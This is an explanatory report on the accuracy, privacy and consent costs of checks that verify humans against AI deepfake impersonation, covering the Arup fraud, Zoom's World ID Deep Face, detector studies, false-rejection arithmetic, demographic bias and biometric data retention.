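# Privacy and Consent Costs of Verifying Humans Against AI Impersonation

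## What is being checked when a call or service asks you to prove you are human?

Human verification is any check that a remote participant is a live human, or is a particular human. Banks run such checks when someone opens an account from a phone, employers run them on applicants they may never meet in person, and meeting platforms have begun to offer them to hosts who want to know who is on a video call. Websites have long used puzzles to keep bots out. The newer checks mostly rely on biometrics, which are measurements of the body such as face geometry or the sound of a voice, because generative AI can now imitate a specific person's face and voice, even on a live call. People who go through these checks spend time on them, hand over a scan or a recording that someone else may keep, and are sometimes wrongly denied access. How much they give up depends on what the organisation is trying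 to find out, which can differ a good deal even between products with nearly identical names.

### The Arup fraud and the losses on record

The best-known impersonation of this sort took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm. According to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He joined a video conference with people he took to be the CFO and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he had suspicions but put them aside. Over about a week he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (roughly US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts.

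The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to legislators from June 2024, gives the police account of the Arup fraud. Police believe the fraudsters prepared the whole conference in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer they were impersonating, so the employee never had a real exchange with anybody. The fraudsters gave their instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. Because a recording cannot respond to an unexpected question, the police advice in the same reply includes asking the other person to turn their head, testing them on something only they would know, and ringing them back. Any of these would probably have exposed the Arup call, and none needs a biometric database.

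The legislator who asked the question cited a study that found deepfake scams in Hong Kong had risen tenfold in a year. But according to the reply, police, who had kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023, had recorded only three cases by the end of May 2024, including a HK$200,000 loan fraud.

American figures are larger, but they include many scams that a check on meeting participants would do little to stop. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of $893 million. That is a little over 4% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported that year. Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI total, and scammers run many of them through chat messages and faked celebrity endorsements. Frauds closer to Arup's fall under business email compromise, in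 which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI counted 135 AI-related complaints of this kind, with $30 million in losses, which is about 1% of all business email compromise losses and slightly more than Arup alone lost in a week.

These counts are surely too low, since the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim noticed or suspected AI, and it notes that many victims of investment scams do not. The bureau also has no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so its data cannot show a trend. Companies that sell verification quote bigger numbers. When Zoom (2026) announced a verification product that April, it cited a Deloitte estimate that AI-enabled fraud in the United States would grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Neither the Deloitte figure nor the FBI's total isolates live impersonation. The official record supports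 the view that the threat is rare per meeting but occasionally ruinous, which is a better argument for checking people before a large payment than at every weekly catch-up.

### Five checks that go by similar names

Suppose Arup had wanted to protect that call. It could have bought several quite different things.

Software for detecting synthetic media checks sound and images for traces of machine generation or editing. It does not require people to enrol or identify themselves, but it does require the audio and video of everyone on the call, including people nobody suspects. Pindrop, Reality Defender and Resemble AI sell such tools through Zoom's marketplace, according to The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman's World to verify that meeting participants are* (2026). A good detector might have flagged the fake CFO, but it would not catch a real person lying about their name, because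 that person's video contains no such traces.

A liveness check tests whether a face or voice comes from a person present now, and not from a recording, mask or generated feed. Engineers call an attempt to fool the camera with an artificial face a presentation attack. Ping Identity, an identity software company, lists printed photos, digital screens, video replays and masks as the usual forms. The check captures a small amount of data, perhaps a few seconds of video. Some systems prompt the user to turn or blink, and others analyze skin texture and depth without a prompt. The Hong Kong police's advice about turning the head amounts to a liveness check by eye. The Arup recording would have failed a prompted check, but a live stranger would have passed because the check does not test identity.

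To find out whether the person on screen was the CFO, Arup would have needed to match them to an enrolled identity. This takes a reference collected earlier, such as a passport photo, a selfie or a voiceprint, which is a template computed from a person's voice. In one-to-one matching, the software compares the person with that single reference. Searching a whole database for a match is a different operation, but a service that holds references for many people could do it. Matching to an enrolled identity is the check that most directly stops an Arup-style fraud, and also the one that requires someone to keep a biometric record attached to a name.

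Proof of unique personhood addresses a different concern, that one operator is running thousands of accounts or one person is claiming a benefit many times. The issuer checks that an applicant is human and has not registered before. The second check requires comparing each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so enrolment is demanding even if later uses reveal very little. The holder can then present a personhood credential, a digital token that proves its holder is a unique human without saying which one. World, the company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, issues credentials of this type based on an iris scan. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* notes that World's device supplies proof of a human and is not an identity provider, a distinction buyers are likely to miss. On the Arup call, a personhood credential alone would have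 shown that some human was behind the video tile, but not who it was.

Continuous verification means running any of the checks above repeatedly or without pause during a session, instead of once at the start. Its purpose is to catch a handover, as when one person passes the interview check and another does the talking. This requires data from the entire session. In an hour-long call, the monitor processes every expression and sentence, along with anyone who walks through the background, whereas a one-off selfie captures a few seconds of a person's face in a pose they chose. Continuous verification would have added nothing at Arup, where the footage was fake from the start.

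### One face check, step by step

Banks, employers and apps usually combine matching with liveness checks, in much the same sequence. For example, a new employee may have to verify herself from home.

To enroll, she photographs her passport or an administrator supplies a picture from her file. Software first performs face detection, which Ping Identity describes as establishing that a face is present and finding its location, scale and orientation. A neural network then turns the cropped face into a biometric template, also called an embedding, which is a string of usually a few hundred numbers used for matching. The network is trained to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart.

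People can, in effect, enrol in a face check without meaning to, by posting photos years earlier. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* describes the process for users who have to prove they own a Facebook or Instagram account. If they go ahead with facial recognition, the company computes embeddings from a video selfie or an ID photo, and also from pictures they have already uploaded to their profiles, including old Facebook profile photos.

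Next comes the live capture. Our employee holds up her phone, and the app records a selfie or a short clip. The liveness test runs on that clip and produces its own score. Separately, the network computes a second template from the clip and the software measures how similar the two templates are. If $x$ is the enrolled template and $y$ the live one, a common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

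$$s = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the network represents the two faces in nearly the same way. Different lighting, aging, a new beard and a cheap camera all lower the value. Because the output is a degree of similarity, somebody has to pick the threshold at which two faces count as the same person.

Suppose the employer sets the threshold at 0.70. The employee scores 0.82 at her desk in daylight and gets in. The following week, in a dim kitchen, she scores 0.66 and the system locks her out. Her sister, who looks like her and has her phone, might score 0.71 and get in. These numbers are invented, but real systems behave this way. Turning away the genuine person is a false rejection, and letting an impostor through is a false acceptance. Raising the threshold causes more false rejections and fewer false acceptances, and no setting eliminates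 both. The organisation chooses the trade-off, but the people being checked have to live with it. How often these errors happen varies a lot between systems and between groups of people.

To pass, the clip must be judged live and the match score must clear the threshold. If either test fails, the service may offer another try, send the case to a human reviewer or close the account, depending on its policy. This can matter more to the person than the error rate. Where the template is stored is also a choice. With on-device matching, the phone or computer stores and compares the template, and the service receives only the result. Otherwise, the template is stored on a server.

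### Zoom and World ID Deep Face

World ID Deep Face, a check for ordinary video meetings, combines liveness, matching and personhood. On 17 April 2026 Zoom announced a partnership with Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, to bring Deep Face into Zoom Meetings, and invited organisations to join a beta. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* covered the beta's opening in May, and Zoom planned to release the app to customers through its marketplace later in the year.

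A participant first makes a one-time visit to an Orb, a spherical camera that photographs the irises and face. The Orb signs the image cryptographically so that software can later confirm it came from a genuine device. When the participant joins a protected meeting, the World App on their phone checks that the signed Orb image, a selfie taken on the phone, and a frame from the live video that the others see all match.

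The check uses three images because matching the selfie to the Orb image shows only that the person holding the phone is the person who enrolled. A fraudster could pass that match as themselves while a deepfake of someone else played in the meeting window on their laptop. Comparing the video frame as well shows whether the person holding the phone is also the person in the meeting.

A host can switch on a Deep Face Waiting Room, which admits people only after they pass the check. During the call, any participant can request a check of any other. Those who pass get a "Verified Human" badge on their video tile and profile. Zoom says that the check happens on the device, that users keep custody of the related data, and that neither Zoom nor the other participants receive any of it. Enterprise customers do receive an attestation that the participant is human and matches their enrolment.

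Zoom and World argue that this approach will stay effective longer than software that inspects video for flaws, because generated video keeps improving and the flaws keep disappearing. The argument has some merit, though both companies had a product to launch. In October Zoom introduced its own deepfake risk detection for video and audio, as Sugue reported in *Zoom unveils AI governance tools for businesses users* (2026), so it has evidently not given up on inspecting footage. Zoom had already said in its April announcement that no single method would be enough.

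One weakness of Deep Face is the user's phone. According to World DAO's technical documentation, the device is not intrinsically trusted, so there is no absolute assurance that it is running the right code or that its camera input is real. The badge could also mislead people, because it certifies that a live, enrolled human is on screen but not that the name under the tile is theirs. A fraudster posing as a lawyer whom nobody in the meeting has ever seen could enrol with his own irises, join under the lawyer's name and wear the badge. Matt Moynahan, who runs the rival firm GetReal Security, called it a blue checkmark for your face in a blog post quoted by Biometric Update. The check is far stronger for a familiar face like that of Arup's CFO, since a fraudster would need the CFO's phone and something that passes for the CFO's face. Even then, it would help only if staff refused to pay without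 it, because an impostor could claim to have a flat battery and continue by text message.

In practice, World ID is limited by its reach. The Next Web put World's network at about 18 million verified users, a small fraction of the people who use Zoom, and 1,500 active Orbs in April 2026. Regulators in Spain, Germany and several other countries have acted against the company. World ID also comes in lighter forms. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three tiers (a selfie, a government ID and the Orb) and notes that each company using World ID decides which one its users must complete.

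### Where people met these checks by late 2026

In nearly every deployment, one party chooses the check and another undergoes it. Vendors tend to call their features optional, and they are optional for the customer who chooses them. The table describes the position of the person being checked.

| Setting | Kind of check | Choice for the person checked | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom with Deep Face | Liveness, matching and personhood | None if the host turns on the waiting room, otherwise a request they can decline | On joining, and again on request |
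| Third-party detectors in Microsoft Teams | Synthetic media | The organisation decides | Throughout the meeting |
| Contact-centre caller screening | Fraud and AI-agent detection | The centre's operator decides | Throughout the call |
| Facebook or Instagram account recovery | Matching | Video selfie or ID | Once per incident |
| Remote hiring | Usually matching a selfie to an ID document | A condition of the job, where the employer asks for it | Usually once |
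| Gig-work selfies | Matching to a profile photo | A condition of getting work | Repeated, a few seconds each time |

The Teams feature is the clearest case of continuous analysis reaching ordinary office workers. Vernet (2026) explains in *Microsoft Teams : détection des deepfakes en réunion* that Microsoft is opening meeting audio and video streams to certified outside vendors rather than building its own detection engine. The vendors' software analyses the streams in real time, and Teams displays warnings to participants. Microsoft scheduled general availability for November 2026. Loupia (2026) notes in *Microsoft Teams va vous avertir si un deepfake participe à votre réunion* that the employer has to select the vendor and authorise it to analyse the conversations. Vernet cautions that quality will vary between vendors, false alarms remain possible, and a third party processes everybody's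 voice and image. A guest from another company may well not know who that third party is.

This is in tension with Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization*, which warns administrators that outside AI tools that join meetings may record people without their awareness or store meeting data beyond the organisation's control, and offers settings to detect and block them. A deepfake detector is also an outside AI tool with access to the meeting, but an administrator has approved it. That approval is a safeguard for the company and a weaker one for the people in the meeting.

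Contact centres are moving the same way. Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop have added continuous detection of fraud and AI agents to live conversations, according to *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026). This is evidence of what vendors sell, but not of how many callers are screened. Callers are less able to object than meeting participants, since they can usually avoid screening only by hanging up.

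In hiring, the worry is access more than money. The FBI counted 691 AI-related employment complaints in 2025, with losses of almost $13 million, and says the aim generally appears to be entry to private computer networks. It describes online interviews in which the applicant's lips do not quite match the voice, or a cough comes with no matching movement on screen. American prosecutors have also brought cases over North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. Those workers were real, unique people, so a liveness check or a personhood credential would not have stopped them. To do that, an employer has to match the face to the identity document, then keep checking that the person hired is the person doing the work. The need for that continued checking is the strongest practical case for repeated checks on staff.

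Since 2016, Uber has occasionally asked drivers to take a selfie before they can accept trips. Software compares the selfie with their profile photo. The camera is off between selfies and drivers know when they are being checked, whereas a detector that runs throughout every meeting gives participants no such breaks.

Microsoft is adding a new Teams feature that checks more than who or what is on the line. It analyzes calls in progress for signs of social engineering and alerts the user, as Endicott reported in *That Teams caller claiming to be IT could soon trigger an AI* (2026). A human con artist using his own voice could trigger an alert, and presumably so could a real IT technician in a hurry.

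## How well do the checks work, and whom do they wrongly reject?

The main argument for machine checks is that people are bad at detecting AI impersonation on their own. Recent experiments suggest that most people in the Arup employee's place would have seen or heard little to confirm his suspicions.

### Spotting clones by ear and by eye

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two short recordings of each speaker. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged whether both clips were of the same person and did not know that some were synthetic. The median listener judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person 83% of the time, and two different people with similar voices to be the same person 11% of the time. Another 300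 listeners, who knew that some clips were AI-generated, heard one clip at a time and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

Matching voices is closer to what a fraud victim does than spotting clones, since someone who gets a call from the boss wonders who is calling, not whether the voice is synthetic. But the clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners spotted clones more accurately in longer, unscripted ones, so a real conversation would give them more evidence to judge from.

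Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a larger test as an online game, in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on real recordings and on clips from 138 voice-synthesis systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game. Their accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, which Müller and Choong interpret as growing distrust of genuine speech. A detector running alongside the game got 94.5% right. The detector was the researchers' own, and Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells detection software. Müller and Choong acknowledge that such detectors often fail on voice systems absent from their training data.

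Practice with feedback after every clip helped players a little, raising their scores from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, but then they stopped improving. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at detecting it. The worst result comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), in which 22 participants classified recordings of scam calls and got 37.5% right, worse than guessing. The sample is tiny, but about 41% of the participants had already attended cybersecurity awareness programmes.

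Video is no easier to judge. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) assembled 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent video generators. An estimated 118 student volunteers watched muted five-second clips and correctly identified 76% of the real ones but only 52.6% of the fakes. They labelled clips from one open-source generator fake 25% of the time, about as often as they mislabelled real footage. The evidence on photographs is more mixed. A study of 50,444 people, cited in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, found about 75% accuracy, whereas participants in one experiment in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* identified only 20% of the synthetic faces as synthetic.

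People judging voices without software also mistake genuine speakers for fakes. Players in Müller and Choong's game called more than a third of real voices fake. The game was about fakes, and people on an ordinary call are much less suspicious, so they probably doubt fewer genuine colleagues and accept more impostors.

### Detectors on fakes in circulation

Software can find traces of fakery that people miss. In Shykula's study, the generator whose clips looked genuine to volunteers was among the easier ones for several detectors to catch. However, detectors tend to work best on the kinds of fake they were trained on, and fakes keep changing.

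Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. Three open-source video detectors that had scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on older test sets scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on this material.

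Commercial products did better. The best reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio, while Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would reach at least 90%. Pindrop and Reality Defender were among the seven vendors, but the results are anonymous. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which clips were fake. The collection leans towards hard cases, since people tend to submit media they cannot judge themselves.

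Better training closes some of the gap. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a simple open-source model more carefully and reached 81% on the same benchmark, close to the best commercial image detector. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 dataset, and the best had an AUC of about 0.70 on the 2026 clips. Retraining that detector on clips from one recent generator raised its average from 0.76 to 0.82 on a subset of the videos, but retraining it on a different generator's clips lowered the average. A vendor that constantly retrains may therefore do much better than the academic scores, and a customer can't easily check whether it does.

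None of these benchmarks consists of live meetings. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) comes closer, with a prototype that tracked where people looked during two-person video calls and reached 82.5% accuracy. That may be promising as research, but an error rate of about one in six is too high for everyday calls.

### Liveness and identity checks on genuine users

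Attackers can beat detectors, liveness systems and matching systems. For most of the people checked, though, it matters more how often a system wrongly rejects them.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsors some of the most useful tests, because they use commercial products and large groups of volunteers. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine passive liveness systems, which judge an image without asking the user to blink or turn, on selfies that 634 people took with three phones. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users. Under office lighting, with a member of staff helping, the study's statistical model estimated that a typical system rejected 1.4%. The estimate rose to 2.8% when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic capture app, and to 5.4%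 in low light.

Results varied widely around those averages. One system rejected no genuine users in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of those using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. Only one of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone in every setting.

Active systems, which ask the user to move, can wrongly reject more people than passive ones. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier DHS test with 660 people, the median active system accepted genuine users only 85% of the time, while the median passive system made no errors on them. But passive systems often achieve this by letting attacks through. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems in a 2025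 follow-up rejected acceptably few genuine users, but only one of those also stopped enough attacks. That system, from Paravision, rejected under 0.5% of genuine users and missed 1.7% of attacks.

A full identity check adds a matching step and an inspection of the ID document, and each stage can go wrong. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) is the most realistic test of the whole process. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues worked with the US General Services Administration, which runs shared services for federal agencies, and asked 3,991 people to photograph their own ID cards and faces on their own phones for five vendors' systems. The best system wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three others between 14% and 16%, and the worst 53.1%. These figures may be too low because they leave out people who gave up partway through.

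Matching a selfie to an ID photo is the most reliable step. In Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, Paravision reported that its system failed to match fewer than 0.08% of genuine selfies, although three of the 16 systems in that test failed to match more than half. Document inspection is much less reliable. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* found that none of the seven systems in the 2025 test was robust. This matters to workers and customers because a returning employee whose phone already holds a good reference may easily pass a check that would have rejected one in ten new applicants.

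### One impostor in 420,000 joins

Suppose a firm checks everyone who joins a meeting and has 20,000 joins a day. Its system wrongly rejects 1% of genuine people, the rate the vendors in Howard's test were aiming for, and catches 95% of impostors. Even under these generous assumptions, the system would wrongly reject genuine people 200 times a day, or 4,200 times in a month of 21 working days.

Now suppose one impostor tries to get in each month. The chance that any particular alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule, which weighs how often impostors set off the alarm against how often everybody else does:

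$$P(\text{impostor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times \frac{1}{420{,}000}}{0.95 \times \frac{1}{420{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{419{,}999}{420{,}000}} \approx 0.00023$$

About one alarm in 4,400 is real. Catching every impostor would raise that only to one in 4,201. Cutting false rejections to 0.1% would help more, but it would still leave about 420 people wrongly challenged for each impostor. For half the alarms to be real, the system could wrongly reject only about one genuine person in 440,000, and no test described here comes close to that.

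The same arithmetic makes a detector's headline accuracy a poor guide to how it will perform in meetings. Researchers usually test detectors on collections with many fakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which compared detectors on real political deepfakes, included a dummy detector that labels every item fake, because that scores well when most of the material is fake. In the firm's meetings, a dummy that labels everyone real would be right 419,999 times out of 420,000 but would miss the only fake.

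The check can be worth running even if few of its alarms are real. If each impostor would have taken what Arup lost, about US$25.6 million, catching one a month would prevent losses of nearly US$5,800 per false alarm. Catching one every ten years would still prevent about US$48 per false alarm, which may well exceed the cost of a few minutes of staff time. The ten-year figure assumes that whoever handles alarms will take the real one seriously after clearing half a million false ones. Both figures leave out the harm to people wrongly rejected, who might miss an interview or look dishonest in front of a client.

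Checking fewer events improves the odds that an alarm is real far more than buying better software does. If the firm checked only the people approving its 100 largest payments each month, and the impostor was among them, it would get about one false alarm for each real one.

### Twelve checks in an hour

Continuous verification multiplies the opportunities for error. If a system checks a participant every five minutes and has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting them each time, the chance of at least one false rejection in an hour is

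$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11%. Over four hours of meetings it is about 38%. This formula treats each check as a fresh roll of the dice, as if failing at ten o'clock had no bearing on what happens at five past.

In practice, a person usually takes each check with the same face, phone and lighting, so someone who is wrongly rejected once is more likely to be rejected again. Suppose 95% of a workforce are wrongly rejected in 0.1% of checks and the other 5% in 18%. The average is still about 1%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the same figure. Over 12 checks, just under 6% of staff would be wrongly rejected at least once, compared with the 11% above. But each person in the 5% group would have a 91% chance of at least one false rejection, and that group would receive about 90% of all false rejections.

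Those numbers are invented, but the phone results above follow the same pattern, and so do results for people listening silently in conversations. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) ran 16 deepfake detectors on recordings of real conversations and compared the results when people were speaking and when they were silent. It set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real footage overall. In one collection of recordings, all 16 detectors flagged people more often when they were silent. In each of two others, 15 did, though the difference was statistically clear for only eight detectors in one of those two and 11 in the other. A junior employee who listens through most of an hour-long meeting would therefore run a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than the person presenting.

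### Skin tone, age, disability, accent and equipment

The best-known evidence on demographic differences in face matching comes from a 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False acceptance rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. In one-to-one matching of good-quality photographs, they were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, though some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. False rejection rates depended more on the algorithm and often differed between groups by a factor of less than three.

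False acceptances harm the person being impersonated, and a stranger of the same sex and background is more likely to pass as them. This weakness was present in the 2019 algorithms and persists in newer ones. In the 2025 DHS matching test, the median system accepted impostors demographically similar to their targets 11 times as often, and only seven of 16 systems kept such errors acceptably low.

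Differences between groups in false rejections depend heavily on the vendor. In the General Services Administration study, one of the five systems wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Another favoured Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, and the system with the lowest overall error rate showed no significant differences. Three other systems came close to the limit for people with the darkest skin, but that group had only 576 people, so the study could have missed smaller gaps. Sirotin (2022) reported a similar pattern in DHS tests of face recognition. The best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the median system missed the test's threshold for darker-skinned volunteers. An organisation can avoid most of this disparity by choosing a better product.

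Age can matter as much. In the earlier DHS liveness test, active systems failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over. The prompts may be part of the reason, since they favor people who react quickly and are used to phone cameras, but the published summary does not establish the cause.

There is little direct evidence on how often the checks wrongly reject disabled people, partly because researchers seldom recruit enough of them to measure it. The gaze-based detector could mistake people with strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes, for deepfakes, its designers warned, because their data included too few people with the condition. Software that treats unusual movement or speech as a sign of forgery could likewise reject people with facial paralysis, a tremor or a stammer. Someone with one of these conditions could fail every check for the same reason.

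Chandra and colleagues found that audio detectors they had adapted to their data were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and nearly 8% less accurate with background noise. These results don't directly measure accuracy on accented English. Müller and Choong cite work by Warren and colleagues showing that preconceptions about accents also mislead human judges, so having a person review rejected callers may not remove the problem.

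Equipment also affects results, and people with lower incomes often have worse equipment. The DHS volunteers in Howard's study all used recent phones from Apple, Google and Samsung, yet their results still differed sharply by model. They did not have to use old phones or cracked lenses, or manage without a well-lit room of their own, as many job applicants do.

### Online exams

During the pandemic, many universities tried something like continuous verification by adopting proctoring software, which watches students through their webcams during remote exams and flags behaviour for an instructor to review. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) found that one such product was significantly more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin. It was also far more likely to flag women with the darkest skin than lighter-skinned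 students or darker-skinned men.

When these systems flag a student, she has to rely on a review by an instructor who now sees her marked as a possible cheat. The software may also catch few actual cheats. Bergmans and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, had 30 computer science students at a Dutch university sit a test and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six. The experiment was small and its cheats were unusually skilled, so it cannot give a detection rate for ordinary students, but it does show that a system can heavily burden honest people without catching cheats.

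### Pa Edrissa Manjang and the Uber Eats selfies

Repeated false rejection can cost workers their income. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. He had continual difficulty with the app's selfie checks, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, published by Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing continued mismatches.

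Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation that October. The company tried to have the claim struck out, but the judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed the refusal in 2023 (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). The EHRC and the App Drivers and Couriers Union paid for his case. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reported the union's argument that the number of selfies he had to take for the app amounted to racial harassment. The parties settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. The company had reinstated Manjang, and he continued to work for Uber Eats.

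The case settled with no admission of liability, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased or whether the driver's race explained the mismatches. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports Uber's position that the check keeps users safe and includes robust human review. Knowing that the courier at the door is the one who passed the background checks does matter for safety. But even if the review was as robust as Uber described, it did not prevent a man from losing access to his work over selfies of his own face. He was also in a poor position to find out why, and the litigation lasted more than two years without reaching a full hearing.

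### Biometric checks for food rations in Jharkhand

Laboratory tests measure how often a system rejects people, but they do not show what happens when a whole population has to pass a check to get something it needs. The best evidence on that comes from the Indian state of Jharkhand, where Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied a requirement that people collecting subsidised food prove their identity biometrically, usually with a fingerprint at the ration shop. The subsidy is India's largest social protection programme, and the check was meant to stop corruption, including shopkeepers recording sales to people who never came and selling the grain elsewhere.

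The state introduced the requirement first in sub-districts that the researchers chose at random. The experiment covered 132 sub-districts and about 15 million beneficiaries. Because the choice was random, differences between the early sub-districts and the rest can fairly be attributed to the check.

The study's 2020 working paper found that requiring a biometric check at the shop did not, by itself, reduce leakage, meaning food that the government pays for but beneficiaries never receive. The requirement slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations, and households that had not previously registered an ID with the programme lost 10% of the value of their benefits. When the state then began using records of authenticated sales to decide how much grain to send to each shop, leakage fell substantially, but so did the benefits that genuine households received.

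In the published version, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The reforms also produced real savings, and a defender could fairly reply that the old system had let intermediaries take food meant for the same households. But the savings depended on how officials used the data, and the fingerprint check had burdened genuine users before it saved any grain.

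The evidence from ration shops in rural India is more relevant to benefit claims, bank accounts and gig work, where people cannot easily go elsewhere, than to video calls. An office worker locked out of a meeting will not go hungry. The harm appears to have come mainly from decisions about how to manage the transition, according to the abstract in the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. The loss among households without a registered ID is consistent with this, because a more accurate fingerprint reader would not have given them the database record they lacked.

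## What can happen to face and voice data after the check?

The images and templates from a face check can last for years, whether the person passed or failed. Several companies usually hold copies, and the person may have heard of only one of them.

### Who keeps what, and for how long

Suppose the new employee verifying herself from home works for a firm that uses an outside verification vendor. The vendor receives her passport photo and video, sometimes with sound, and stores them with the templates on servers it rents from a cloud company. Her employer gets the result and may get the images too. The vendor and the employer can each keep a log of the check. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), from a leading American vendor, lists the user's IP address, device type, approximate location and copy-and-paste activity among the data the company may collect.

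Retention terms vary widely. Entrust (2025), which runs the verification service formerly called Onfido, publishes its terms for US users. Cash App's *Biometric Privacy Policy* and Amazon's *About Facial Data* come from companies that have their users verified. Cash App uses Persona for its face scans, and Amazon may too. Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment* covers profiles that Teams users can create to reduce background noise and label speakers.

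| Service | How long it keeps the data |
|---|---|
| Entrust, US users | Biometric data up to 365 days; photos, video and audio up to three years |
| Persona, identity checks | Face data until the check is complete, or up to three years after the last interaction, as the customer instructs |
| Persona, age checks | Deleted at once, unless the customer asks to keep some of it |
| Cash App | Biometric data 14 days at Persona; Cash App's own copy follows its privacy notice |
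| Amazon | Facial data up to two years |
| Microsoft, Teams profiles | Until the user opts out, for a year without use, or up to 90 days after the organisation deletes the account |

Entrust destroys biometric templates within a year but can keep the video for three years, and anyone holding the video can compute a new template from it. If someone refuses consent partway through the check, Entrust extracts no biometric data, but it can keep any photos and video they have already submitted for up to three years, depending on its client's instructions.

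Persona's business customers largely decide what happens to the data after a check. The data can be kept for at most three years after the last interaction, a limit that matches one in the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). An employee who is checked every month restarts the three years each time. If she wants her data deleted, Persona refers her to its customer, which is her employer.

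Companies have decent reasons to keep some of this data. Entrust uses biometric data to check whether it has verified the same person before, which can expose a fraudster applying under several names. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep identity records. A worker in Pa Edrissa Manjang's position might also want the company to keep the selfies it rejected, as evidence that the software was wrong. But a vendor can recognise a repeat applicant from a template without keeping the passport scan or the video.

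### Why a leaked face differs from a leaked password

A stolen password works only until its owner changes it, which takes a minute. Well-run sites also store only a hash of the password, the output of a one-way function, and check whether what the user types produces the same hash. Ordinary hashing does not work for faces, because two selfies of one person never give exactly the same template, and the smallest difference in the input produces a completely different hash. Most systems therefore need the templates in usable form during the comparison. Encrypting stored templates, as Persona does, protects them from someone who steals only the files, but not from an intruder who also gets the key.

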